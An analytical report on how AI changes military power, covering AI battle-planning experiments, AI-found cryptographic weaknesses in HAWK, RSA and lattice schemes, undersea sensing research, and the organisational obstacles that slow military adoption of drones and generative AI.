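| DASH-1, 2025 | One planning step | Not given | Seven times as fast | No more mistakes than people made |
| DASH-2, July 2025 | Matching weapons to targets | 3 plans in 16 minutes | 10 plans in 8 seconds | Some would not have worked |
| DASH-3, September 2025 | Planning across air, sea, space and cyber | About 19 minutes, 48% viable | Under a minute | 97% viable for the best tool |
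| MASH, May 2026 | Identifying objects, matching weapons and planning | One task in 50 to 60 minutes | Five or six tasks in that time | No figures |

In the Air Force's DASH-2 experiment, AI produced plans 400 times as fast as the human staff, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). Its errors, such as choosing a sensor unsuited to the weather, were subtle enough that only an expert would catch them. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* reports that the tools were as accurate as people. Both accounts could be right, because people also produce plans that don't work. One adjustment to one tool's algorithm would have raised its share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. For that tool, two more weeks of ordinary engineering might have helped more than a better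 model.

Two of the companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. The value of each extra option falls quickly. If the quality of plans were spread evenly between 0 and 100, the best of three plans would score 75 on average, the best of ten 91 and the best of 300 more than 99. Going from three plans to ten would add 16 points, while the next 290 would add fewer than nine. A staff that took one minute to check each plan would also need five hours to get through all 300.

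DASH-3 produced the most impressive comparison, but the conditions favoured the machines. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley 2026), the Air Force's own account, reports the 97% figure only for the best tool. Breaking Defense adds that this tool's developers had reformatted all the briefing data so it could read them. The Air Force deliberately gave the crews unfamiliar problems and put them under time pressure. Most crew members knew air operations but not the other domains, and they had to absorb about 20 pages of briefing material beforehand. The tools received the same material and retained all of it. A crew working on a familiar kind of mission would probably have done better than 48%.

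None of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and writing courses of action is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model of planning. If all 13 took equally long, making one instant would speed up the whole process by only 8%. The results of MASH fit this pattern. When AI helped with three linked steps, one officer estimated that his team completed five or six tasks in the time it had needed for one, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management*. That gain is large but far below the 400-fold speed-up of a single step in DASH-2, and the officer gave his estimate while researchers were still analysing the data.

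Claims about how much AI speeds up whole headquarters vary widely. CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, which argues for smaller staffs, says that AI cuts decision times from days to minutes. Scale AI, which sells planning software, advertises a much smaller time saving of 36% from a project at two American commands in *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, which would make planning about 1.6 times as fast. The lower figure may be closer to what a large headquarters can expect, since Scale AI has a commercial incentive to advertise a large saving.

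Missing information also limits planners. ScienceBlog reports that RAND expects local commanders to keep making many decisions even if AI becomes brilliant at planning, because units at the front know things that headquarters doesn't.

The published DASH results show that software can work faster than a human staff. They don't show how much the next model would add, because they don't compare successive generations of a model on the same problems.

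### Traps that only one side can see

Pruet and colleagues think returns from planning could jump. They define a planner's horizon as the number of successive decisions ahead for which it can reliably judge the consequences. Suppose an army finds an undefended road to a port, but taking it would let the enemy destroy a bridge on the fourth move and cut off the army's supplies. A staff that can look only three moves ahead would take the road, so an enemy that can look four moves ahead could set this trap undetected. Looking one move further would let the staff avoid it. Pruet and colleagues therefore expect a state's options to jump when its horizon becomes long enough to detect typical traps.

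They also expect AI to make such traps more common. Suppose a trap loses one unit if the enemy ignores it and gains ten if the enemy falls for it. Setting it is worthwhile if the chance of success is above 9%. If AI halves the potential loss, a 5% chance is enough.

The number of options rises suddenly only if many traps have similar depths, as with the thresholds of other military tasks. If there are instead five equally valuable traps at each depth, a side that sees eight moves ahead can set ten traps that an enemy who sees six would miss, and each further move it sees adds five more.

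Uncertainty makes the gains from better models even more gradual. To spot a five-move trap, a planner has to predict all five moves correctly, and its chance of doing so rises with its accuracy per move rather than jumping at a threshold.

The computation needed to plan further ahead is another reason to doubt a sudden jump, though a better model could avoid much of it. If each side has ten options per move, looking three moves ahead means examining 1,000 sequences, and every further move multiplies that number by ten. A model with good enough judgement to safely discard all but three options at each move could look six moves ahead by examining 729 sequences, doubling its planning depth without extra computing power.

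Real traps might still cluster around certain times. American air planning runs on a 72-hour cycle, and if an enemy knew that staffs rarely looked further ahead, many useful traps would close on the fourth day. A single trap could also matter more than all the others, for example if it destroyed a fleet. But a commander who keeps troops and supplies in reserve can survive a trap without foreseeing it.

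Pruet and colleagues cite a theory of how many steps ahead people think in games and a method that lets language models search through several lines of reasoning, but they offer no military data for their argument. The Air Force has begun to explore similar questions in a 2026 experiment that used game theory and gave crews ambiguous problems with no perfect answer, but Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration in latest DASH* reports no speeds or error rates from it. A more direct test would give crews tools that look different numbers of moves ahead and count the traps each crew falls into.

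## Can AI speed up the science behind new weapons, sensors and codebreaking?

AI might help scientists invent a new kind of sensor, which might find missile launchers that no model can now pick out among decoys. How much AI helps depends largely on how quickly scientists can test their ideas. A mathematician with a new method for breaking a cipher can try it on a computer the same day, but an engineer with a new way to detect submarines has to build the device, take it to sea and find a submarine to test it on. If a model produced good ideas ten times as fast, the mathematician could get nearly ten times as many results, but most of the engineer's extra ideas would have to wait for sea trials.

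### Codebreaking as a search

AI suits codebreaking because anyone can quickly check a proposed break. RSA, a widely used encryption method, relies on the difficulty of finding the two prime numbers whose product is part of the public key. Finding them might take longer than a human lifetime, but anyone can check a proposed pair with one multiplication.

*Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), a paper from the American nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, estimates how AI changes the cost of searching for faster factoring algorithms. Six experts who each earn $20,000 a month might produce one promising idea in a very good year, for roughly a million dollars. AI agents can generate and test a thousand candidate algorithms in a few minutes for a few hundred dollars. At $300 per thousand, each attempt costs 30 cents, so the agents' ideas could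 be three million times less likely to work than the experts' and still be equally good value.

An agency's chance of breaking a cipher follows an S-shaped curve as its model improves, so model quality matters a great deal in the middle of the range and very little at either end. Suppose the agency can make a million independent attempts. If each attempt has a one-in-a-billion chance of success, the agency has a 0.1% chance of finding a break. At one in ten million the agency's chance is 10%, at one in a million 63%, and at one in 100,000 almost 100%. In practice the attempts aren't independent, because a model may try thousands of versions of the same wrong idea. Some ciphers may also have no weakness to find.

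In July 2026 Claude Mythos Preview found a weakness in HAWK, a digital signature scheme (a method of proving who sent a message) that NIST, the US standards agency, was evaluating. *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (Birch, 2026) reports that HAWK had survived two years of expert review. The model worked largely on its own for about 60 hours and found a hidden symmetry in its mathematics, apparently for about $100,000 in computing time. The table gives Anthropic's estimates of the work needed to break each version of HAWK (reported by The Hacker News, 2026).

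| Version | Operations before | Operations after | Reduction | Practical to attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | 2^64 | 2^38 | 67 million times | Yes |
| HAWK-512 | 2^150 | 2^108 | 4 trillion times | No |
| HAWK-1024 | 2^288 | 2^182 | About 10^32 times | No |

The largest reductions had no practical value. A computer that performed 10^18 operations a second would still need about ten million years to break HAWK-512. HAWK-256, a small test version, was broken because breaking it was already close to the limit of what computers can do. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) also describes a new attack on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither discovery affected any system in use.

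### How far away is RSA?

The public record for factoring an RSA challenge number had stood at 829 bits since 2020 before it was broken twice in September 2026, according to *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026). The first new record was RSA-260, which has 260 decimal digits, or 862 bits. Stephen Weis of Anthropic then factored an 896-bit number, using Claude to adapt existing software to run on otherwise idle graphics processors (GPUs). His record therefore seems to come more from engineering than from new mathematics.

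The 896-bit run took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, according to Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, which implies about 1,100 GPUs working at once. The usual formula for the best publicly known method, the number field sieve, gives a rough idea of how much harder longer keys are. The work needed to factor a number N is roughly proportional to

exp(1.92 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3)).

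By this formula, a 1,024-bit key takes about 30 times as much work as the 896-bit number, so the same GPUs would need about ten months. A 2,048-bit key takes about 35 billion times as much work, so they would need nearly a billion years. If AI made the software ten times faster, the shorter key would take one month and the longer one almost 100 million years. That speedup would be very useful against old equipment with short keys but useless against modern equipment.

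Google DeepMind's agents, working with cryptographers, have since found ways to forge 1,024-bit RSA signatures and factor 1,024-bit keys with fewer resources. Kovacs (2026) reported the results in November in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*. Keys of 2,048 bits or more remained secure against both methods.

### The attack on lattices

A large enough quantum computer could break even long RSA keys, although nobody has built one. NIST has therefore published "post-quantum" standards, including ML-KEM for agreeing on secret keys and ML-DSA for signatures. Both rely on lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions, because some lattice problems seem hard even for quantum computers. About 70% of the browser traffic that reaches the network company Cloudflare already uses ML-KEM (Martin, 2026, *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat,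 cryptographers say*).

On 30 November Anthropic published four papers of results that an internal version of Claude had found. Three support the security of lattice cryptography, and the fourth describes a quantum attack on the structured kind of lattice that the standards use. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a panel of cryptographers who saw the results in advance, gives the attack's running time as roughly

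n^(poly(k) × log n),

where k is the number of structured components, n is the size of each one, and poly(k) is a polynomial in k. If k stays fixed while n grows, the time rises far more slowly than cryptographers had believed possible. That is a major mathematical advance.

But the standards keep n fixed at 256 and gain strength by increasing k. With logarithms to base 2, n^(log n) is 2^64 when n is 256. If poly(k) is 16, the total becomes 2^1024. The panel found that the attack would actually need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations against even the smallest versions of the standards. Older attacks need vastly fewer operations and are still far beyond practical reach. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026), an explainer from the security firm Trail of Bits, also concludes that the attack does not break lattice cryptography.

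The panel expects researchers to improve the attack soon, but nobody knows whether they can make it practical. Separately, OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis has led to slightly faster attacks on structured lattices using ordinary computers. The panel still recommends moving to the new standards, because a quantum computer could break the old systems with far fewer resources. It also advises combining schemes that rest on different mathematics, so that one discovery can't defeat them all.

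### Weaknesses that nobody will describe

Two days after the lattice papers, the White House's cyber office (ONCD), the NSA, and CISA, which protects civilian infrastructure, announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) then confirmed that each had found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They said the weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

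Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the companies will not publish their methods. Soghoian (2026) complains in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that the government has not named the affected encryption either. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the discoveries let anyone read messages today or only reduce a safety margin.

Anthropic and OpenAI are bringing forward their own move to post-quantum cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, called the discovery new and valid, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it and expected it to remain "the domain of national security". That would fit an attack that needs a state's computing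 power, although he gave no details.

*Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that NSA guidance suggests longer keys, such as 3,072 bits for RSA, for classified systems that can't yet move to post-quantum cryptography. By the formula above, a 3,072-bit key takes nearly four million times as much work to factor as a 2,048-bit one, so it could stay secure even if attacks improved considerably. But the guidance does not identify any algorithm as broken, and the formula covers only known methods.

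### How a break gains and loses value

An agency that breaks its target's cipher can read messages that were useless to it the day before, but the break loses value as targets change their systems. Suppose a break lets the agency read 100,000 messages a month at first, and 5% of the remaining traffic moves to a new cipher each month. The agency can read about two million messages in total. If news of the break leaks at the start and 20% of the remaining traffic moves each month, the total falls to 500,000. Secrecy quadruples the return, which gives a state a reason to hide a discovery even though its own citizens may use the same cipher.

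Cryptography is much quicker to replace before it is in use. HAWK's designers confirmed the flaw and withdrew the scheme from NIST's process before it could become a standard. For systems already in use, an executive order that President Trump signed in June gives US agencies until 2035 to finish moving to post-quantum cryptography, with earlier deadlines for the most important systems. Britain wants its highest-priority systems to move by the end of 2030.

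NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* urges organisations to plan for changing algorithms, since cryptography is developing faster than they are used to. If they can change algorithms quickly, the next break will lose its value sooner. NIST (2026) also wants a faster transition and remains confident in its new standards. Changing algorithms has risks too. Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, found the NSA's urgency surprising and pointed out that the post-quantum algorithms are all relatively new. Two years of expert review had missed the flaw in HAWK, which was also new.

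Breaking a cipher remains useful even after a rival replaces it, because the agency that broke it can still read the messages it has stored. The NSA warns that adversaries already collect encrypted data in the hope of reading it later. Suppose an agency has stored ten years of a rival's traffic, and each message loses 20% of its value every year. Breaking the cipher would immediately open an archive worth about as much as four and a half years of new traffic.

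Breaking a signature scheme gives an attacker no such archive, because a forged signature is useful only while somebody still trusts the scheme. This may be one reason Trump's order requires important systems to replace their key-exchange methods by 2030 and their signature schemes by 2031.

A rival that makes the same discovery can also end a lead. Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses separately, and they point out that they are not the only research labs. If they found the same weaknesses, a foreign lab with a similar model could probably find them too. Soghoian cites a Reuters report that the NSA has already made the American labs stop AI research on cryptography. He considers such a ban unwise and expects it to fail. It could make American defenders slower to find weaknesses without affecting anyone abroad.

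### A century of submarine research in ten years?

Pruet and colleagues give a dramatic example of how AI could speed up a science that needs experiments. If AI made research on undersea sensing ten times as fast by 2030, navies would have sensors by 2040 that they would otherwise have expected in about 2130. The United States plans twelve Columbia-class submarines, which carry nuclear missiles and depend on staying hidden. Before the last one first deployed, the science of undersea sensing would already be fifty years beyond the level once expected at the end of that submarine's service life.

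The example assumes that every part of the work becomes ten times as fast. Suppose instead that half the time goes on sea trials and construction that AI does not speed up. By Amdahl's law, overall progress is then only

1 / (0.5 + 0.5/10) ≈ 1.8 times as fast.

Ten years would bring about 18 years of progress, so the sensors available in 2040 would be those previously expected in 2048. If trials and construction accounted for only a tenth of the time, ten years would bring 53 years of progress.

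A speed-up of 1.8 could still cause serious trouble for a submarine fleet. Generous and colleagues note that work on the first Columbia-class submarine formally began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and the class should serve until late in the century. Suppose its designers planned for the sensors they expected in 2085. If progress became 1.8 times as fast in 2030, those sensors would arrive in about 2060, when the submarines might have 25 years of service left.

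Generous and colleagues are more optimistic about the research itself. They group new methods of identifying undersea vehicles with codebreaking, as problems whose solutions are easy to check. That is true of some of the work. A team can test in an afternoon whether a new algorithm can separate submarines from background noise in old recordings. But the recordings can't show how a new sensor will behave in a winter storm, or whether it will detect a submarine quieter than any the navy has recorded.

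### The physical limits on detection

Seawater absorbs radio waves and light, so navies search for submarines mainly by sound, and designers have spent decades making submarines quieter. A sensitive magnetometer can also detect the slight disturbance a steel hull causes in the Earth's magnetic field, but the strength of that disturbance falls with the cube of the distance. If the sensor's own noise limits detection, its range grows only with the cube root of its sensitivity.

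A magnetometer ten times as sensitive can therefore detect a submarine only about 2.2 times as far away. Suppose today's sensor works at 500 metres. To reach 5 kilometres, it would have to be 1,000 times as sensitive. Each sensor would then cover about 80 square kilometres, and a fixed network would need roughly 127,000 of them to watch ten million square kilometres of ocean. That is a hundredth of the 12.7 million needed at the original range, but a navy would still have to build, place, power and maintain all 127,000.

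Greater sensitivity also stops helping once the magnetic noise from waves, rocks and the upper atmosphere exceeds the sensor's own noise. A good AI model might separate a weak signal from that background. Pruet and colleagues describe a long-standing effort to use AI for this and to combine several kinds of signal, such as sound and magnetism.

AI might also help to find better sensor materials. Superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance, make extremely sensitive magnetometers but need heavy cooling. One that worked at higher temperatures would make these sensors easier to use at sea. Pruet and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that generative AI was beginning to show promise in the search but had produced no confirmed breakthroughs. Even a successful material would remove the cooling equipment but not the ocean's magnetic noise.

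### What AI has accelerated so far

Generous and colleagues estimate how long three scientific advances would have taken at the old pace. Between 1994 and 2016, the accuracy of predicted structures for the most complex proteins rose from about 14% to 32%. At that rate, predictions would not have matched the accuracy of the AI system AlphaFold until the 2070s. The weather model FourCastNet ran 45,000 times as fast as traditional simulations, a gain that faster computers alone would not have delivered until 2045. AI also identified nearly 400,000 new stable inorganic compounds, which would have taken 160 years at the previous rate of about 2,500 a year.

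These advances matter to weapons designers, who use simulations of similar complexity and want better materials for armour, stealth and hypersonic missiles. But all three were computational. AlphaFold learned from decades of laboratory measurements of proteins, and no comparable public data exist for submarines. The 400,000 compounds are predictions, and most may have no military use. A laboratory that made and tested one a day would need more than 1,000 years to test them all.

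AI agents now help with other parts of research. Google's AI Co-Scientist can summarise papers, propose hypotheses and design experiments with feedback from people. Sakana AI's AI Scientist wrote a paper that a scientific workshop accepted. Neither demonstration measures how much sooner a laboratory reaches a useful result. Pruet and colleagues had found very few such measurements by early 2026, but they thought the case for a large acceleration was growing stronger.

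Connecting fields could be one source of increasing returns. Generous and colleagues cite a study by Sourati and Evans of discoveries that needed ideas from different specialists. When those specialists were several human connections apart, discovery slowed by more than 50% on average, and by more than a decade in some cases. A model that covers both fields could propose the combination before the specialists meet. The number of possible pairs also grows faster than the number of fields, from 45 pairs with ten fields to 190 with twenty, although most pairs may yield nothing useful.

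Automating experiments could matter even more. Suppose a laboratory spends 30% of its time on ideas, 50% on experiments and 20% on analysis. If AI makes ideas and analysis ten times as fast, the whole process becomes 1.8 times as fast. If robots also make the experiments ten times as fast, the whole process becomes ten times as fast. The second gain is much larger because experiments take up most of the time that remains after the first. This is the best argument for expecting returns in science to accelerate, but it depends on the experiment. Robots can mix chemicals all night, but they can't shorten the months needed to test a sensor in both summer and winter.

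Pruet and colleagues also quote Kapoor and Narayanan, who warn that AI could slow science if better predictions encourage researchers to keep flawed theories longer. For example, a navy might keep improving a model that predicts how submarine noise travels and never investigate detection methods that don't use sound. The model would improve on every test, even as quieter submarines made the approach less useful. Sceptics also cite evidence that science has become less productive as the number of papers has grown. If so, AI that writes more papers might not bring more discoveries.

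At the other extreme, Microsoft's chief executive wants to compress the next 250 years of progress in chemistry and materials science into 25, the same tenfold acceleration as in the submarine example. To reach that goal, AI would have to help laboratories make and test materials as well as predict them.

### From a discovery to a weapon in service

Before a force can use a new material or sensor in a weapon, engineers have to design the weapon, test it, find suppliers and manufacture it in quantity. Generous and colleagues report that even modest changes to American nuclear warheads typically take a decade.

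Suppose a new weapon needs five years of research and ten years of engineering, testing and production. If AI makes the research ten times as fast, the total falls from 15 years to 10.5. Making the research instant would save only another six months, but halving the later work would save five years. A better design tool or a second test range might then be worth more than a model that makes discoveries faster. AI could also help with the later work, for example by using simulations to choose which tests to run, if the simulations are accurate enough for officials to trust.

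Codebreaking avoids most of the delay involved in fielding new hardware. An agency with a practical method can use it on stored messages as soon as its computers are ready. A cryptographic discovery could therefore give a state new intelligence within weeks, while a new submarine sensor might take so long to reach the fleet that a rival discovers the same thing in the meantime.

Generous and colleagues want the American weapons laboratories to find out what AI can do by using it to attempt breakthroughs on a large scale. They argue that no theory can predict what 100,000 agents on a supercomputer might discover, and that rivals would hide any success. They also want closer partnerships with AI companies. In November 2025 they wrote that defence laboratories had little ability to use the most powerful models for many important tasks, mainly because they lacked computing infrastructure and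 bought technology too slowly. Pruet co-wrote both this paper and the OpenAI one, with different colleagues, so the two are not independent evidence that science will change rapidly.

The Los Alamos paper doubts that the United States could modify its existing nuclear forces quickly enough to counter a stream of AI discoveries. It suggests preparing a wide variety of other ways to retaliate, including options that the country developed but chose not to deploy, though it accepts that this could start an arms race. A state that already has a tested design can skip years of work that faster research would not shorten, but it still has to build the weapon.

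## Why are armed forces slow to benefit from more capable models?

Before a force can fight well with a new weapon, its people have to learn how it works, and the organisation has to adapt its training, supplies and rules. Adoption can take years even when the technology is trivial. In 2013 the US Army began developing a replacement for its fitness test of push-ups, sit-ups and a two-mile run. It didn't settle on the new test until June 2025, as Steckler recounts in his Carnegie paper on what slows AI in the American military.

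Such delays matter more when a technology improves quickly. AISI estimates that the length of the cyber tasks AI can complete has grown almost sixfold a year. At that rate, a unit using a two-year-old model can complete tasks only about one thirty-fourth as long as the newest model can. Cutting the delay to one year would let the unit complete tasks almost six times as long, the same gain as from an extra year of progress by developers.

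### Money and organisation

Horowitz (2010), in *The Diffusion of Military Power*, sets out adoption-capacity theory, which argues that a state adopting a military innovation needs both the money to buy or build the technology and an organisation that can change how it recruits, trains and operates. Al Jundi's *The Diffusion of Military Power*, a magazine review of the book, gives the example of the Soviet navy in the Cold War. The Soviet Union had the money, and naval experts who had learned from Germany's experience, but it never built an aircraft carrier comparable to America's. Part of the problem was organisational, because money can't replace the years that a carrier's pilots, deck crews and escort ships need to practise together.

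A subscription to a frontier model costs far less than an aircraft carrier, so which forces benefit from AI probably depends more on organisation than on money. Horowitz suggests in *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power* that using AI effectively could require considerable organisational change. He told ChinaTalk he worries that American companies will lead the world in AI breakthroughs while their government lags in using them, and that China might make the breakthroughs later but adopt them faster.

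In *The Innovation Fallacy*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding (2024) makes a related argument about whole economies. He holds that the countries that gain most from a major technology are the ones that spread it widely, whoever invented it. Between about 1870 and 1914, the United States used machine tools in almost every branch of industry, though it did not make the world's most sophisticated machinery. By 1907 American factories had more than twice as much machine horsepower per worker as British or German ones. Technical schools had trained many competent engineers, and common standards for parts such as screw threads made machines easier to use everywhere.

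Ding thinks the United States is also better placed to spread AI. In 2024 he counted 159 American universities with at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference, against 29 in China. Steckler is less confident, because America struggles with the mechanisms for spreading technology, and China has invested in them. Ding's figures also describe the civilian economy, and a country's army can lag far behind its businesses.

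In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) argue that armed forces draw their engineers, suppliers and ideas for a general-purpose technology from civilian industry. In 1904 Russia pioneered the use of electronic countermeasures in combat, but its electrical industry was too weak to support wider military use. Russia's electricity generation per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930.

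These theories apply best when thousands of units have to change. They apply much less to work such as codebreaking, which a small team can do with some computers.

### Drones that still need pilots

Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, sorts the obstacles to military AI into eight kinds: technical, cultural, bureaucratic, political, industrial, testing, integration and oversight. His main example is the autonomous drone, which would navigate and make decisions without a human pilot. He chose it partly because it is one of the hardest cases, and he expects the military to adopt office software more easily.

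The technical obstacle is that the best models do not fit on a small drone. A frontier model runs in a data centre, and the enemy may jam the drone's radio link, so the drone has to carry its own computer and battery. The best object detectors that can run on board perform roughly 30% worse than their laboratory versions. Models that can reason about what a camera shows take far too long to reach a decision in battle.

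A better frontier model does little for a cheap drone until engineers can shrink it or manufacturers produce a more efficient chip. The kind of detector that drones have traditionally carried has also nearly stopped improving on leading benchmarks. These detectors recognise familiar types of equipment fairly well, but telling a wrecked tank from a working one requires a more sophisticated model. Large aircraft have more room and power, and Steckler thinks the computers and sensors needed for capable autonomy are probably within reach for the YFQ-44A, an uncrewed jet that will fly alongside fighters.

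Training data is also scarce. The self-driving car company Waymo has recorded more than 500,000 hours of driving in the places where its cars operate, and it still uses remote staff to help the cars in difficult situations. No drone maker has comparable data from the next battlefield. Even at sea, where there is less clutter, uncrewed ships have trouble detecting whales because their developers have so few examples of them.

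Most drones in Ukraine therefore depend on human pilots. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025, and soldiers say a new pilot needs about three months to become minimally effective. Software helps mainly at the end of the flight. With terminal guidance, the pilot selects a target and the drone keeps flying towards it even if the radio link fails. Steckler cites a March 2025 CSIS report that found AI-assisted navigation raised the share of drones that reach their targets from about 10–20% to 70–80%.

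This assistance is cheap. One Ukrainian company sells guidance modules for $300 each. Suppose a $700 drone reaches its target 15% of the time, so each arrival costs about $4,700. If adding the module raises the success rate to 75%, the drone costs $1,000 but each arrival costs only about $1,300. But a drone can reach its target without destroying it, and the strikes remained imprecise. From 75%, even a perfect system could raise the number of arrivals by only another third.

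The gain also looks smaller because drones can avoid jamming without AI. Many Ukrainian drones now trail a fibre-optic cable back to the pilot, and radio jamming can't disrupt that link. When the Pentagon held a competition for cheap drones, a Ukrainian fibre-optic drone won the first phase with 99.3 points out of 100, more than ten ahead of the runner-up.

### Obstacles outside the technology

Cultural resistance can keep armed forces from benefiting from a good idea even after a successful trial. In Iraq in 2006, a US Army brigade paired Apache helicopters with drones, and its commander recalled that missions succeeded up to 95% of the time, compared with 80% for either working alone. From 2014 the Army tried to make the arrangement permanent using the Shadow, an ageing drone that took too long to launch and couldn't fly in some weather that an Apache could. Some units left their Shadows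 at home when they went to war. The Army nevertheless kept the programme until 2025. In 2021 it named one squadron its top aviation battalion, partly for its commitment to the pairing, so officers had little reason to report that it wasn't working.

Bureaucracy slowed the Replicator Initiative, a 2023 plan to field thousands of autonomous drones within two years. It had delivered only hundreds by its deadline in August 2025, whereas Ukraine uses about 9,000 drones a day. Most of those delivered were Switchblades, which cost about $100,000 each and had already struggled in Ukraine. Officials told Steckler that the programme had to use the services' existing contracts, and that a committee from the services chose the aircraft. Bowne (2023), in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*, surveyed and interviewed people at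 AI companies. Respondents considered the Pentagon an attractive customer, but its contract law and purchasing rules were among the biggest obstacles to working with it.

The political obstacle is often Congress's refusal to let the armed forces retire old aircraft. For more than a decade, the Air Force has tried to retire the Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone, and spend the money on one better suited to electronic warfare. Congress has repeatedly refused because it found the replacement plans unsatisfactory. Lawmakers may sometimes be right about such plans, but in the meantime the money is spent on operating old equipment.

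Manufacturing may be the hardest limit to remove. Chinese companies make 90% of the drones sold commercially in the United States, and American manufacturers depend on China for batteries and rare earth minerals. One manufacturer told reporters that building drones without Chinese parts was "literally 100 times more expensive". An American factory worker costs over $5,000 a month, compared with about $500 at one Ukrainian drone company. America and its allies dominate the advanced chips used for autonomy, but each drone also needs many simpler chips, and China is on course to control that market.

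The race to build more capable models can even make the shortage worse. AI companies buy Caterpillar engines to generate electricity for data centres, and companies that build uncrewed ships, which could use those models, need the same engines.

Testing took up much of the life of the Fire Scout, an uncrewed Navy helicopter. Northrop Grumman won the contract in 2012 and the aircraft flew a year later, but the Navy did not clear it for operations until 2019. After accidents and upgrades, the Navy decided in 2024 to give it up. Ukraine has cut the approval time for uncrewed systems from one or two years to as little as two weeks, because a cheap drone that fails costs little to abandon. "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it," one soldier told Steckler. That approach would be reckless with an aircraft that carries heavy weapons or flies close to friendly troops.

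Integration means fitting a system into a unit's daily work and persuading people to trust it. In 2024, while the US Navy was fighting the Houthis off Yemen, the captain of one warship postponed an AI-based software update because of doubts about using it in combat. The decision may have been wise, but the ship could not benefit from any improvement in the software until somebody trained the crew and explained when to rely on it. Fielding systems in larger numbers creates other difficulties. Parts of the Ukrainian front are so crowded with drones and jammers that units interfere with their own side's signals.

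Human oversight sets the final limit. Pilots told Steckler that they waited about five minutes for permission to attack in Iraq in the early 2000s, but up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s. If better software cut the time needed to identify a target from two minutes to ten seconds, the whole process would be about 26% shorter with a five-minute wait, but only 3% shorter with an hour's wait. The benefit of the same software can therefore depend heavily on the rules of engagement. Looser rules would speed up the process but remove some of the checks that prevent mistaken strikes.

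### What a major war would change

Steckler expects a war against an equal opponent such as China to remove some of these obstacles quickly and leave others in place.

| Obstacle | Expected effect of a major war |
|---|---|
| Political | Falls early, though partisan conflict could return in a long war |
| Bureaucratic | Eases along with politics as officials accept more risk |
| Cultural | Slows adoption at first, then gives way under pressure |
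| Technical | More money and talent help, but the hardest problems may remain |
| Testing | Speeds up, but commanders still demand basic reliability |
| Industrial | Output grows, but missing parts and costly labour remain |
| Integration | Remains difficult however urgent the war is |
| Oversight | Some approvals speed up, but people keep authority over the use of force |

War can push governments and armed forces to change quickly. The United States created a War Production Board within weeks of the attack on Pearl Harbor and gave it sweeping power over industry. Some Ukrainian leaders dismissed cheap drones as too crude until soldiers at the front demanded them. But even a country fighting for its survival can't learn everything quickly. The United States agreed in May 2023 that Ukraine should receive F-16 fighters, a 1970s design. The first jets arrived 15 months later. Ukraine needed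 several more months before it could fly them consistently, and suffered crashes linked to pilot error during that time.

Rushing new equipment into service also causes problems. In the Second World War, the United States put the B-29 bomber into production before testing was finished, and engine problems destroyed more of the aircraft than the enemy did. A smaller war may not create enough urgency to speed up adoption. American troops in Iraq waited years for vehicles that could withstand roadside bombs, and hundreds died in the meantime.

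The length of the war also matters. If a force needs 18 months to put a new drone into service and the war lasts six months, a breakthrough on the first day won't affect the outcome. Steckler concludes that what a military has built and practised with before a war will matter far more than what it can improvise during it.

### How many people in the Pentagon use generative AI?

Office software has spread much faster than drones. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a portal where its staff can use commercial AI models. It passed one million users within two months, according to the Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*. By September 2026, 1.7 million of the Pentagon's 3 million personnel had used it, and about 500,000 seemed to use generative AI almost every day, according to Harper's (2026) report from a conference, *GenAI.mil attracts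 about half a million ‘power users’*.

Other official figures conflict with these. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) appeared within a day of Harper's article, so officials must be using different dates or different definitions of a user. In June the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said that 1.5 million people were using AI "every day" (DefenseScoop, 2026), three times the September estimate of near-daily users.

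The number of prompts also suggests that most people use the portal only occasionally. The Department of War (2026) said in June that over 1.6 million people had sent "tens of millions" of prompts in about six months. Even 90 million would average only 56 prompts per person, or about two a week, although many had joined partway through. If half a million of them use it nearly every day, most of the others must hardly use it.

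Staff mainly use the portal for office work, such as generating reports for Congress (Hale, 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*). They had built about 100,000 AI agents to help with their jobs by April, and the Department counted hundreds of thousands in June. At the end of August, ChatGPT joined Google's Gemini on the portal, in a version for controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret (Oliverio, 2026, *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform*). The Pentagon also plans to make frontier models available on its secret and top-secret networks.

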